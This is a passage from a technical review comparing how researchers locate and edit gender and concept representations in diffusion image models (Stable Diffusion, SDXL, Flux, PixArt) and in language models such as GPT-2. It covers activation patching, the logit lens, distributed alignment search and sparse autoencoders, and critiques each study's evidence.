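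Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) traced a word's influence through the text encoder and the image network in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They damaged the vector for a word such as "Van Gogh" with random noise until the picture no longer followed the prompt. Then they copied one layer's activations from an undamaged run into the damaged run at every step and checked whether the picture followed the prompt again. A later paper, *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024), identifies the model they used as Stable Diffusion v1.5.

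In the text encoder, it was enough to restore only one state, the output of the first self-attention layer at the last token of the damaged phrase. This layer comes soon after the damage, so restoring it gives the later layers much of what they would normally receive. In the U-Net, the influence was spread over many layers. Restoring the cross-attention in the middle block recovered the action in the prompt, but not its objects, style or colours.

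This limits what the apple experiment on v1.4 shows. A strong edit to the update from the middle attention layer could put an apple in a corner, but Basu and colleagues' evidence suggests that v1.5 doesn't depend on the cross-attention there alone for an apple to appear in the image. The model has fifteen other cross-attention layers, and the tracing restored only one layer at a time.

### Gender in the prompt vectors

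The argument over CLIP's share is most practical in work on gender, because it determines which network to correct. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, took 418 captions with the word "person" or "people" and made a version of each for women and for men. They compared the neutral version with the other two by cosine similarity, first in the text encoder's output and then in the finished latent, using the same starting noise for all three:

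| | Prompt vectors, v1.4 | Final latent, v1.4 | Prompt vectors, v2.0 | Final latent, v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral and feminine | 0.909 | 0.770 | 0.980 | 0.767 |
| Neutral and masculine | 0.931 | 0.798 | 0.982 | 0.790 |

In v1.4, the text encoder already places "person" closer to "man" than to "woman". *MoESD* (2024) similarly reports that text vectors for occupations fall into two groups according to their gender stereotype. At least some of the gender imbalance in the bottleneck therefore comes from the text encoder.

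V2.0 has a different text encoder, and its gap in the prompt vectors is only 0.002, compared with 0.022 in v1.4. Yet its gap in the final latent is almost as large as v1.4's, 0.023 compared with 0.028. This suggests that the U-Net adds an imbalance of its own, but doesn't prove it. All of v2.0's prompt vectors are very similar, so a difference of 0.002 may affect its U-Net more than it would affect v1.4's.

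*LightFair* (2025) attributes more of the bias to the text encoder. It reports that the U-Net adds very little bias when the text vectors contain little, for instance when the prompt specifies the attribute. But a prompt for "a female doctor" already specifies the gender, so this result is weak evidence of how much bias the U-Net adds when the prompt is just "a doctor".

Mansi, Kori and Leofante (2026), in *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs*, argue for correcting both the text encoder and the U-Net, because the U-Net learned to work with one particular set of text vectors. In their comparison, methods that corrected only one network made the genders more balanced but produced many more pictures without the intended subject. Correcting the text encoder first and then adjusting the U-Net to match avoided most of these failures. This fits the idea that the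 two networks depend on each other, although the failures could also come from edits that were too strong.

The training history supports the same conclusion. If most of the training pictures with "doctor" in the caption showed men, the U-Net would learn to draw mostly men, even if CLIP's vector for the word were neutral. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) notes that CLIP's training data isn't public, which makes CLIP's contribution harder to trace.

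### Separating the two sources

Researchers could separate the two sources for nouns by training a small model with v1.4's design on pictures of the 1,000 rated nouns, giving each noun a fixed random vector instead of CLIP's. Random vectors contain no information about which nouns are alike, so a probe trained on the vectors of 800 nouns could not predict the ratings of the other 200. If a probe trained on the bottleneck's activations could, the image network must have learned from the pictures that bears resemble wolves more than teapots. Comparing this model with an identical one that received CLIP's vectors would show how much CLIP's arrangement of nouns adds.

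Researchers could use v1.4 itself to test where differences between pictures of the same noun come from. They could generate many pictures of doctors from one prompt and pair runs that produced a man with runs that produced a woman. They would then copy the bottleneck activations from the woman's run into the man's at each step, leaving the man's starting noise unchanged. Both runs use the same CLIP vectors, so if the man became a woman, those vectors could not explain the change.

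The swap would need a control, because a bottleneck from another picture may not match the skip connections. Copying the activations from a picture of a different man would show how often a swap alone changes perceived gender or spoils the picture. If swaps from pictures of women changed perceived gender far more often, the bottleneck would carry information about the individual doctor that did not come from the text encoder.

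## How does this work differ from interpreting a language model?

Researchers have made this kind of swap, called activation patching, in language models since at least 2020. A language model predicts the next token of a text. Given "The doctor said that", it assigns a probability to "he", to "she" and to every other token in its vocabulary. Researchers can use the pronoun to study how the model links "doctor" with gender, much as they use the figure in the picture for Stable Diffusion v1.4. The language models below are all transformers, which are stacks of layers that process every token and keep the same number of channels throughout.

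### Giving "doctor" the activations of "woman"

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, studied GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. For each prompt they computed the ratio

y = p(anti-stereotypical pronoun) / p(stereotypical pronoun)

For the doctor, this is the probability of "she" divided by that of "he", so a value below 1 means the model favours "he". They then replaced the occupation with a word for the other gender, here "woman", and measured the total effect:

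total effect = y("woman") / y("doctor") − 1

The worked example uses a nurse, which reverses the pronouns, so y is the probability of "he" divided by that of "she". After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y was 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, which raised y to 13.1. The total effect was about 93.

To find out which parts of the network carry this effect, they kept the doctor in the prompt but gave one part of the network, z, the activation it has for "woman":

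indirect effect = y("doctor", with z from "woman") / y("doctor") − 1

The test used 2,873 prompts, made from 17 sentence templates and 169 occupations. The neurons with the largest indirect effects were mostly in the word embeddings and the first layer. The test's design makes this result likely, because replacing the earliest activations of "doctor" with those of "woman" is almost the same as changing the word.

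They also tested attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. The prompts were sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where changing "she" to "he" changes which person the pronoun probably refers to. In GPT-2 small, replacing 10 of the 144 heads had as large an effect as replacing all of them. The first six heads the search selected came from layers 4 and 5.

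The total effect itself is harder to interpret because it includes ordinary grammar as well as the stereotype. Its average over the occupation prompts was 112 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in the same network with random weights, and Vig and colleagues conclude that training causes the gender bias. But if a model gave "he" and "she" equal probability after "doctor", y would be 1. If y for "woman" were 13.1, the total effect would still be about 12, because "she" is the normal pronoun for a woman. The starting ratio y("doctor") is therefore a cleaner measure of the stereotype.

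Researchers still use prompts of this type. *Beyond Patching* (2026), for example, compares "The photographer wished that", where the expected pronoun is "she", with "The man wished that", where it is "he".

### Where the doctor is

The same question about gender involves quite different measurements in the two models:

| | GPT-2 small | Stable Diffusion v1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | "The doctor said that" | "a photo of a doctor" and random noise |
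| Each activation vector belongs to | A token and a layer | An image position, a layer, a step and a guidance pass |
| Number of vectors | 48 across all 12 layers | 6,400 at the bottleneck alone |
| Runs of the network | 1 for the next token | 100 for one picture |
| Output | A probability for every token | One picture |
| Measure of gender | Probabilities of "he" and "she" | A classifier's labels for many pictures |

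In the text, "doctor" is always the second token, so researchers know where to intervene. In the picture, the doctor's face may be at any of the 64 bottleneck positions, or spread over several, and it moves when the starting noise changes. Swapping activations between two pictures can therefore put the doctor's face from one picture where the other has a wall.

Information also flows in only one direction in GPT-2. Each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the later words "said that" can't affect the vector for "doctor". The U-Net has no such restriction, so a bottleneck vector from the corner of the picture may contain information about the person in the middle.

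### One shared stream and a U-Net with bypasses

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. For one token, the final vector is

h_L = h₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_L

where h₀ is the token's embedding and Δₗ is what layer l adds. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the model's output scores are a linear function of this sum, so researchers can calculate how much each layer contributes directly. For the doctor, layer l favours "he" over "she" by

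Δₗ·(w_he − w_she)

where w_he and w_she are the vectors that the model uses to score the two words. This is exact only if the scale of the final normalisation stays fixed. It also leaves out anything layer l does by influencing later layers.

The U-Net has a similar sum only within one grid size. The middle attention layer adds its update to its input, so Tinaz and colleagues could record that update, Δ, separately. Convolutions change the grid size on the way down and up. After the bottleneck, a residual block joins its 1,280 channels with 1,280 from a skip connection and mixes them. Because no single sum runs from the bottleneck to the output, researchers can't divide the score for a male doctor among the layers in this way.

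This affects what a failed intervention means. If researchers replace GPT-2's whole stream after one layer, at every token, with the stream from another text, the prediction must change to that of the other text, because the later layers have no other source of information. Replacing v1.4's whole bottleneck doesn't guarantee a corresponding change, because the skip connections still carry the original activations.

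### Reading an unfinished prediction

A transformer turns its final vector into probabilities by normalising it and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one column per token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same calculation to an earlier layer:

pₗ = softmax(norm(hₗ)·W_U)

Here hₗ is the stream after layer l, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The lens can be applied to the last token of "The doctor said that" to get the probabilities of "he" and "she" at every layer. Early layers often give unrelated words, and later layers get closer to the model's final prediction.

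The method has limits. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear among the top words. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, says the main assumption is that intermediate activations use the same coordinates as the output. The choice of token also matters. At "doctor", the lens shows guesses for the next word, perhaps "said", so a link with gender could be present there even if no pronoun ranks high.

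The logit lens applies a language model's own output weights to its intermediate activations to get token predictions. This doesn't work on the v1.4 bottleneck, because the U-Net's last layer takes a larger grid with fewer channels, and even if the shape matched, the layer would only predict noise. Researchers can train a linear probe for perceived gender instead, but they lose the advantage of using the model's own output weights.

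Another option is to decode an intermediate state with the model's own later layers. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) does this for Huginn, a language model that applies the same group of layers repeatedly. Besides the logit lens, it uses a "coda lens", which passes the intermediate state through the model's last two transformer blocks before reading it. Diffusion Lens similarly uses the whole image network to read the text encoder. Doing the same from v1.4's bottleneck would require activations for the skip connections, which would themselves supply much of the picture.

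V1.4 makes a new guess at the clean picture at each step, so researchers can follow its prediction across steps, but not across layers. The guesses show when a recognisable man or woman appears, but not which layer was responsible.

### Repeated passes and two sets of activations

GPT-2 needs only one pass to predict the pronoun. If it continues the sentence, it runs again for each new token, with "he" now part of the input. Later passes can then get the gender from that word without using the stereotype about doctors again. Similarly, once the noisy latent in v1.4 starts to show a man, later denoising steps can get the gender from the latent.

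Stable Diffusion v1.4 and GPT-2 both generate output through repeated passes with the same weights. GPT-2's task is always to predict the next token, but v1.4's task changes with the noise level. When v1.4 generates an image of a doctor, a bottleneck direction might affect at step 5 whether the doctor becomes a man, and at step 35 only the shape of his beard.

Claims about v1.4 are harder to test because it generates an image over many steps. To show that a direction represents perceived gender throughout generation, researchers need to add it at individual steps, because adding it at every step shows only the combined effect. An early change can also alter the latent so much that activations at later steps can no longer be compared with those from the original run.

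Guidance also means choosing which activations to interpret, because each step has one set with the prompt and another without it. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that the features without the prompt represent more low-level visual information. The set without the prompt could be a useful control. If a probe on those activations detects at step 30 that the doctor looks like a man, that information must have come from the latent, because that pass doesn't include the word "doctor". An ordinary run of a language model has no pass that keeps the partly finished answer but removes the question.

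### One probability or a hundred pictures

For GPT-2, a single run gives the exact probabilities of "he" and "she". For v1.4, researchers have to estimate the share of women from samples. If the true share is one half, a set of 100 pictures has a standard error of

√(0.5·0.5/100) = 0.05

so the estimate could easily be off by ten percentage points. Generating those pictures takes 10,000 passes through the U-Net, and a classifier still has to label them. An intervention that changes the share of women by two points is therefore very hard to detect in pictures, while the same change in a pronoun's probability is visible at once.

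However, the pronoun is a narrower measure. In the nurse example, "he" and "she" together had a probability of only 25.5%, so the model would usually have continued with another word. The ratio between them describes only one position in one wording, and a model may express a bias in other ways.

Longer texts also require sampling. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) had the language model OLMo-7B-Instruct write descriptions of patients with particular diseases. It replaced the activation at the last token of the disease name, at layer 18, with one from a prompt about a male patient. For multiple sclerosis and sarcoidosis, it compared 1,000 descriptions before and after the change. The replacement activation had little effect at its normal strength, but multiplying it by two or more made every description about a man. About 60% of the descriptions contained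 the word "gender" followed by "male" or "female", so the study didn't need an image classifier.

Images allow a spatial check that text does not. Researchers can compare a feature's active positions with the outline of a doctor's coat, or change the bottleneck at the positions in one corner and see whether the intended object appears there. A token's position is its place in the sentence, and no mask shows which part of "The doctor said that he was tired" contains the doctor's gender. The spatial check is more useful for objects with an outline, such as a coat, than for perceived gender, which depends on many parts of the figure.

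### Stereotypes in newer language models

*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) compares an internal measure of gender with the behavior of four language models. The researchers took nine pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", averaged each word's vectors over 6,000 contexts, and used PCA to find the main direction in which the pairs differ. The dot product of this direction with a first name's vector measures how feminine the model's representation of the name is. The same name had a more feminine vector after a stereotypically female occupation and a more masculine one after a stereotypically male occupation. Names that people use for both genders shifted most.

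The researchers then inserted 470 names into biographies with the gendered words removed, and asked the models to identify each person's occupation. For each of 28 occupations, they measured how strongly a name's femininity affected the model's accuracy and how strongly the name's internal gender score correlated with the probability of the correct occupation. Across occupations, these two measures had a rank correlation of 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.76 in Mistral-7B.

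"Physician" was one of the exceptions, because its internal measure indicated a bias that the predictions didn't show. Doctors were also the clearest exception at the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion v1.5. This may be a coincidence, since the tasks differ and the image study covered few occupations. But in both kinds of model, an internal link between an occupation and gender doesn't reliably predict what the model produces for that occupation.

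*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) sets the stereotype against other information. In its main example, the text refers to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she", and the model has to choose a pronoun for the technician. "They" is correct, "she" repeats the latest pronoun, and "he" follows the stereotype, so the choice shows which influence prevailed. A comparable picture would show a doctor with a female patient, but CLIP's label for the whole picture wouldn't show whether it referred to the doctor or the patient.

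To find where these influences are in the network, they used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS). It learns a subspace, a set of directions in the stream, and swaps only the part of the activation that lies in it:

h′ = h_base + P·(h_source − h_base)

Here h_base comes from the text under test, h_source comes from a second text, and P keeps only the part of their difference that lies in the subspace. If P keeps everything, the intervention is an ordinary activation swap. Researchers train P so that the swap changes the pronoun as a given hypothesis predicts.

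They trained these subspaces in six models, using three sets of 14,400 examples. On the set designed to isolate the stereotype, the answer after the swap matched the stereotypical pronoun in 38% (OLMo-2-1B) to 95% (Qwen2.5-7B) of cases. A random choice among three pronouns would match about a third of the time, so the result for OLMo-2-1B, the smallest model, is weak. In the published example, both texts are about a technician, so a "he" after the swap could be the model's original answer rather than something the swap introduced.

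The paper describes three separable subspaces, but its tests separate only the one for the latest pronoun from the others. The subspaces for the stereotype and for the correct pronoun behaved alike when the researchers applied them to the other sets of examples. A further test with attention heads suggested that this is because both seem to use heads that retrieve an occupation and its pronoun as a unit.

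Trinley and colleagues also combined the three influences in a simple formula to predict the pronoun probabilities of ten models. They report that it accounts for 91% to 99.5% of behaviour, but these figures measure how similar the predicted probabilities are to the real ones, not the share of correct predictions. The stereotype alone gave a similarity of 87% to 99%. Removing terms from the formula was more informative. Without the stereotype and the latest pronoun, the similarity for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 91.5% to 70%, while removing the correct pronoun made no difference.

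No study of v1.4 has separated the influences on a doctor's perceived gender this finely. The bottleneck interventions don't show how the stereotype about doctors competes with other information in the prompt or the latent.

### Directions and superposition

Finding linear directions works well in both kinds of model. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) subtracted the average activation for sentences by novices from the average for sentences by experts, just as researchers find a smile direction from faces with and without a smile. Adding this direction to Gemma-2-2B's activations while it judged job applicants raised the share it would hire from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 24.8%. They report that stating a user's gender also shifts the internal measure of expertise, but in a caption they describe the differences for gender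 and race as not significant. The direction's effect on hiring is therefore much clearer than its link with gender.

Both kinds of model may also use superposition. A network can fit in more properties than it has dimensions by giving each one its own direction and letting these directions overlap slightly. Suppose an activation is a sum of feature vectors of length 1, h = Σ z_c·f_c. Reading off feature a with a dot product gives

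f_a·h = z_a + Σ z_c·(f_a·f_c)

where the sum runs over all the other features. This second term is interference. In 1,280 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.03. If ten other features are active with a strength of 1, the interference is typically about 0.09, which is small compared with a signal of 1. With a thousand active features, it would be about 0.9. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at a time.

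One neuron or channel can take part in many unrelated features, so replacing a neuron to change a doctor's gender may change other things too. This is one reason newer studies look for directions or subspaces, whereas Vig and colleagues tested neurons one by one.

### Sparse autoencoders and their weaknesses

SAEs are meant to undo superposition, and they work in much the same way in both kinds of model. Their features are easier to name in a language model. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* describes how researchers can multiply a feature's vector by the unembedding matrix to see which words the feature makes more likely. They can then name a feature that favours "he", "him" and "his" without collecting labelled pictures, though this method relies on the same assumption about coordinates as the logit lens.

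Even a convincing name doesn't establish what a feature does in ordinary use. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes an SAE feature for awareness of gender bias in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's 2024 language model. Normally, the model completed "I asked the nurse a question, and" with several sentences, most of which used "she". When the researchers fixed the feature at five times its highest normal value, the model instead explained that people typically use a feminine pronoun here because nursing has historically been a female profession. When they fixed a feature for hatred and slurs at twenty times its maximum, the model produced hateful text. They caution that the model wouldn't necessarily do this in normal operation. The same caution applies to the apple edits on v1.4, which used very large coefficients.

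A harder test is whether SAEs do better than simpler methods, such as a difference of averages, and the evidence on this is indirect. Trinley and colleagues chose DAS partly because it had come first in a benchmark of popular methods for locating a causal variable in language models. DAS learns from labelled examples, so this suggests that labels are valuable when researchers already know what they are looking for, but it doesn't settle how SAEs compare with a difference of averages. In image models, DiffLens gave better-looking edits with an SAE than without one, though only in its developers' own test on a face model.

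In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025), Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues tried an alternative to SAEs that takes less compute on FLUX.1, a newer image model built as a transformer. The method builds its dictionary from activations taken directly from the data, so it needs no training by gradient descent. Its features were about as interpretable as SAE features in an automated test, in which another AI model described the features and checked the descriptions. When the researchers looked at the features themselves, however, the SAE features more often represented concrete objects such as hats and faces, while the alternative mostly captured colours, textures and regions. Both methods did better than single neurons.

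They also found that a standard SAE from work on language models doesn't always suit image activations. Neighbouring positions in a picture resemble each other, and in FLUX.1 a few dozen directions contained most of the variance, which would be unusual in a language model. Without normalisation, more than 99% of the SAE's features never became useful, yet it still explained over 60% of the variance. After normalisation, fewer than 30% were inactive. The SAEs for v1.4's bottleneck explain a similar share of the variance, but that alone doesn't show how many of their features are in use.

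## Do the findings hold for later image models?

Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), from 2023, kept the U-Net of v1.4 but made it larger. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 then replaced the U-Net with a transformer, so they have no stage at which the picture's grid is smallest. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) describes these diffusion transformers as the new state of the art, but researchers still work on U-Nets. For example, *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) removes unwanted concepts from a fast version of SDXL.

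The word "bottleneck" fits each of these designs less well than the one before:

| Model | Grid in the middle | Channels | Neighbouring attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 8×8 | 1,280 | Larger grid |
| SDXL Turbo | 16×16 | 1,280 | Same grid |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | 64×64 | 3,072 | Same grid in every layer |

The grids of all three models grow with the size of the picture. In v1.4, the middle attention layer is the only one that works at the smallest grid, but in SDXL other attention layers do too.

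### Four blocks at SDXL's smallest grid

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, studied SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that needs only one to four steps per picture. The prompt enters its U-Net through 11 blocks, each with several attention layers. They removed each block's update in turn and kept the four blocks whose removal had the most visible effects: the last block on the way down, the middle block and the first two on the way up. All four work at 16×16 resolution. They trained an SAE on each block's updates, the same kind of quantity that Tinaz and colleagues recorded in v1.4, using 1.5 million prompts.

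Removing the last block of the downsampling path changed the composition, including the size and framing of objects. The first block of the upsampling path seemed to add local detail, and the second added most of the colour and texture. The middle block's effect was hard to describe.

To measure the features' effects, they strengthened each one in proportion to its own activity, as DiffLens does. The table shows how much the pixels changed, on a scale that runs to 765, when they added ten times a feature's usual contribution. The last column gives the average CLIP similarity between pictures that strongly activate the same feature:

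| Block | Change where the feature is active | Change elsewhere | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last on the way down | 128.9 | 105.6 | 0.76 |
| Middle | 59.9 | 29.8 | 0.70 |
| First on the way up | 88.6 | 37.1 | 0.74 |
| Second on the way up | 98.9 | 34.7 | 0.73 |

Even at eleven times their usual strength, the middle block's features changed the picture less than half as much as the composition block's did. (The paper's caption swaps the two columns of changes, but its text supports the order used here.) The middle block's features were also only slightly more specific than its single neurons, scoring 0.70 against the neurons' 0.67. Random pictures scored 0.57. Several of the features responded to position as much as to content, such as the bottom right of a face or the border of the picture.

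In v1.4, edits to the middle attention layer's update moved apples and books. The narrower claim about this layer does not hold in SDXL, but the broader finding, that the smallest stage can steer the layout, may well hold, because SDXL's composition block sits just before the middle and works at the same grid size. The weak update also doesn't conflict with *SCALEX*, which found a broadly similar order of occupations in SDXL. *SCALEX* used the middle block's whole output, which can still contain what the composition block added.

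Surkov and colleagues also moved features between two runs that started from the same noise, one prompted for a cute bunny and the other for a cute pig. They picked the features whose activity differed most between the two animals, added the pig's and subtracted the bunny's. They tested nine kinds of edit, with 20 to 47 examples each. For a given amount of visual change, SAE features brought the picture closer to the new prompt than neurons did, except in edits meant to delete an object. SAE features also did better than moving the region's whole update without an SAE, though that simple method was "highly effective" too.

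Few of the selected features came from the middle block, which Surkov and colleagues take as a sign that the block has low causal impact. But the selection ranks features by how much their activity differs between paired prompts, not by their effect on the image. It also left out most of the composition block's features, probably because the paired prompts describe similar compositions. The table above is better evidence about the middle block.

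### From one step to twenty-five

Surkov and colleagues trained these SAEs using only images that SDXL Turbo generated in a single step, then applied them to Turbo's four-step setting and to the ordinary SDXL model, run for 20 steps. The explained variance stayed high throughout, and the set of active features soon changed little from step to step. Adjusting a single feature could also edit images that SDXL generated in 25 steps.

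One dictionary can therefore serve a whole run, at least in SDXL. Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate dictionary for each step they studied, which leaves open whether v1.4's features would also carry over between steps. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the best SDXL dictionaries used 160 active features at a time instead of 10 or 20, and more active features make reconstruction easier. Turbo is also a distilled copy of SDXL, so the result is weak evidence about unrelated models. A feature that is present at every step can still have different effects at different steps. In SDXL, style features began to work later in the run than composition features, much as in v1.4.

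Guidance caused a problem that would also arise in v1.4. When Surkov and colleagues added a feature for tiger texture in both passes, it had no visible effect, even at double strength. It worked when they added it only in the pass with the prompt, and worked best when they also subtracted it in the other pass. They say that the two effects inhibit each other. The guidance formula explains this more simply, as it does for a shift at v1.4's bottleneck. An edit in both passes keeps its original strength instead of cancelling out, while an edit only in the pass with the prompt is multiplied by 1 + ω. Also subtracting the feature in the other pass raises that factor to 1 + 2ω.

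### Maps of a concept in Flux

A diffusion transformer cuts the latent into small patches and treats each patch as a token. The patches exchange information in every layer, and their number stays the same from layer to layer. In the first part of FLUX.1 (Flux), the prompt's tokens are included in the same attention operation and each layer updates them too, whereas v1.4's prompt vectors stay fixed throughout the U-Net.

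ConceptAttention uses this design to show where a concept appears in a picture. To find a dragon, it works as follows:

1. The software turns the word "dragon" into a vector with the model's own text encoder, and does the same for a few other words, such as "sky".
2. In each layer, these concept vectors draw information from the patches and from one another, using the weights that Flux normally applies to prompt tokens. The patches ignore them, so the picture stays the same.
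3. The software compares each patch's attention output oₓ with each concept's output o_c, and turns the dot products into scores with φ = softmax(oₓ·o_c).
4. It averages the scores over several layers.

Helbling and colleagues tested the maps on 4,276 photographs with one main object each. They added noise to the photographs, ran them through Flux, and compared the maps with hand-made outlines. The mean IoU was 71.0%, compared with 59.9% for Flux's ordinary attention between patches and prompt and 64.6% for an older method based on SDXL's cross-attention. On photographs that could contain several kinds of object, the maps scored 51.4% and the SDXL method 11.0%.

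These scores are far above the 0.26 that Tinaz and colleagues got from v1.4's bottleneck, but the tasks differ too much for a fair comparison. Here the object was already in a half-noised photograph and the software had been given its name, whereas in the v1.4 test the object had not yet appeared.

Later layers gave better maps than earlier ones, and combining all the layers worked better than using any single one. The maps are correlational, since the concept vectors never influence the picture. Each concept vector also takes in information from the picture being mapped, so the maps don't come from one fixed direction for "dragon". When the vectors didn't take in this information, the mean IoU fell to about 35%.

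### Sparse autoencoders in two transformers

Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, trained an SAE on each of the 28 layers of PixArt-α, another diffusion transformer. Activations change a great deal between noisy and nearly clean steps, so they gave the SAE the step as well. Before encoding an activation x, it computes

x_mod = x·(1 + scale) + shift

where the scale and shift depend on the step and start from values in PixArt-α's own normalisation layers.

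The gain on new data was small. The mean squared error fell from 0.0126 to 0.0102, and the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions rose from 0.962 to 0.964. A plain SAE that pooled all steps was already nearly as good, which agrees with the result from SDXL. The high similarity is less impressive given that the SAEs may use up to 5% of their features at once, or about 3,700 of the 73,728 features in the largest dictionary.

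To find out what the features represent, Huang and colleagues chose a concept, collected 1,000 pictures of it, averaged their activations in the second-to-last layer, and looked for patches that matched. They found features for near, far and shadow, for eagles and their beaks, and for the ornate Rococo style and its windows and doors. Because they started with the concepts, these results show that PixArt-α's activations contain such features, but not that such features are typical of the dictionary. They also strengthened features for old age in a picture of a boy, which made him look visibly older. They give only single examples of the edits and don't report a success rate.

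Shabalin and colleagues concentrated on layer 18 of FLUX.1 and on pictures generated in a single step. Adding a feature often had the effect suggested by the pictures that activated it most, but only if the prompt was already related to that effect. For example, an anime-style feature changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Subtracting features removed only small details, and adding them at all seven steps, rather than only the first five, left visible faults. The researchers suggest that later layers can do little with a feature unrelated to the picture that earlier layers have begun.

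### What replaces the bottleneck?

Shabalin and colleagues chose layer 18 because it lies halfway through the model's parameters. Surkov and colleagues chose the same layer for a small test on Flux, because its activations were unusually large and because removing or swapping layers pointed to it. Layer 18 is a sensible place to look, since two groups chose it for different reasons. But Surkov and colleagues added their features to the output of layer 18 and every layer after it, so their successful edits don't show that layer 18 matters most. Huang and colleagues edited the second-to-last layer of PixArt-α, and Helbling and colleagues averaged the last 10 of the 18 layers they used in Flux.

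No single layer plays the bottleneck's role, and the design gives little reason to expect one. Attention can average away noise, as downsampling does in a U-Net, but it does so in every layer. Any Flux layer is still a better place to study than v1.4's bottleneck in one respect, because its patches and prompt tokens are nearly everything the later layers receive. Only the noise level and a CLIP summary of the prompt reach those layers separately, and no skip connection brings them activations from earlier layers. Replacing a layer's entire output would therefore determine the prediction at that step almost completely, as in GPT-2.

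One layer's patches are a complete record of what the model has computed so far, but they contain about 12.6 million numbers, 154 times as many as v1.4's bottleneck. Researchers still have to find the few directions that matter for a doctor's face.

### Do the same concepts appear?

Tinaz and colleagues expect similar concepts to emerge whatever the architecture. The three transformer studies support this with regard to what the concepts are about. Flux's activations indicate where objects are, PixArt-α's distinguish near from far, and both models have features for objects and styles. This is not very surprising, because all these models learn from captioned pictures and have to depict the same kinds of things.

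It is less clear whether later models organise concepts in the same way as v1.4. The cartoon feature in v1.4 affected a wide range of prompts, while the anime feature in Flux needed a suitable prompt. The timing is only loosely similar. Huang and colleagues saw PixArt-α's features change abruptly when outlines formed, which is consistent with the layout settling before the details. They didn't test how late an edit could still move an object.

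A stricter test would run v1.4 and Flux on the same noised photographs and pair up features that are active in the same places. Comparing two SAEs trained on v1.4 from different random starts would show how many pairs to expect within one model. If v1.4 and Flux shared nearly as many, that would support the prediction.

### Perceived gender inside a transformer

Image models without a U-Net still show an imbalance in their pictures of occupations. Gupta and Brown audited four models, including Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a transformer, and none drew occupations in line with the US workforce. The skew was weaker in the transformer than in SDXL, so newer models aren't always more skewed. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) reports that Flux drew men in 98% of its pictures of high-income jobs and 79% of its pictures of low-income jobs.

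In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier to predict perceived gender from the middle layer of two transformers, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, averaged over all the patches. They used it to search for prompts that never mention gender but still skew the pictures towards men or women. One such prompt for Stable Diffusion v1.5 described a doctor with compassionate eyes and a warm smile, and 85% of the pictures showed women.

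A language model extends the prompt "A photo of a person working as a" word by word, and the search keeps the versions s with the highest score

log P(s) + λ·log p̄

P(s) is the probability that the language model gives the wording, p̄ is the classifier's average probability for the target gender, and λ sets the balance between them. The table gives the share of pictures that showed the target gender, with the best setting of λ for the guided search. In the last column, the researchers simply asked the language model for subtly biased prompts and used no classifier:

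| Model | Target | Ordinary prompts | Guided by the classifier | Asked for bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux | Men | 55% | 68% | 81% |
| Flux | Women | 42% | 53% | 68% |
| SD 3.5 | Men | 51% | 71% | 79% |
| SD 3.5 | Women | 31% | 36% | 47% |
| SDXL | Men | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| SDXL | Women | 25% | 83% | 50% |

In the transformers, the classifier moved every figure in the right direction, so the middle layer probably contains some information about perceived gender. But the shifts are modest. If the published margins are standard errors, no increase in the transformers reaches twice its standard error, and choosing the best λ after seeing the results inflates them. Asking the language model for bias worked better in all four cases, without access to the image model's activations.

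The guided search was much stronger in SDXL, with a classifier on the U-Net's middle block, than in the transformers. The bottleneck may not be the reason, because Plitsis and colleagues judged each candidate prompt from only one starting noise in the transformers, to save computation, and from ten by default in the U-Nets. Averaging over every patch may also have diluted the information in the face patches.

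The classifiers predict gender, not occupation, although every prompt names a job. The search also changes only the prompt and doesn't edit the activations directly, so it can't show whether Flux uses the direction its classifier found when it generates an image of a doctor.
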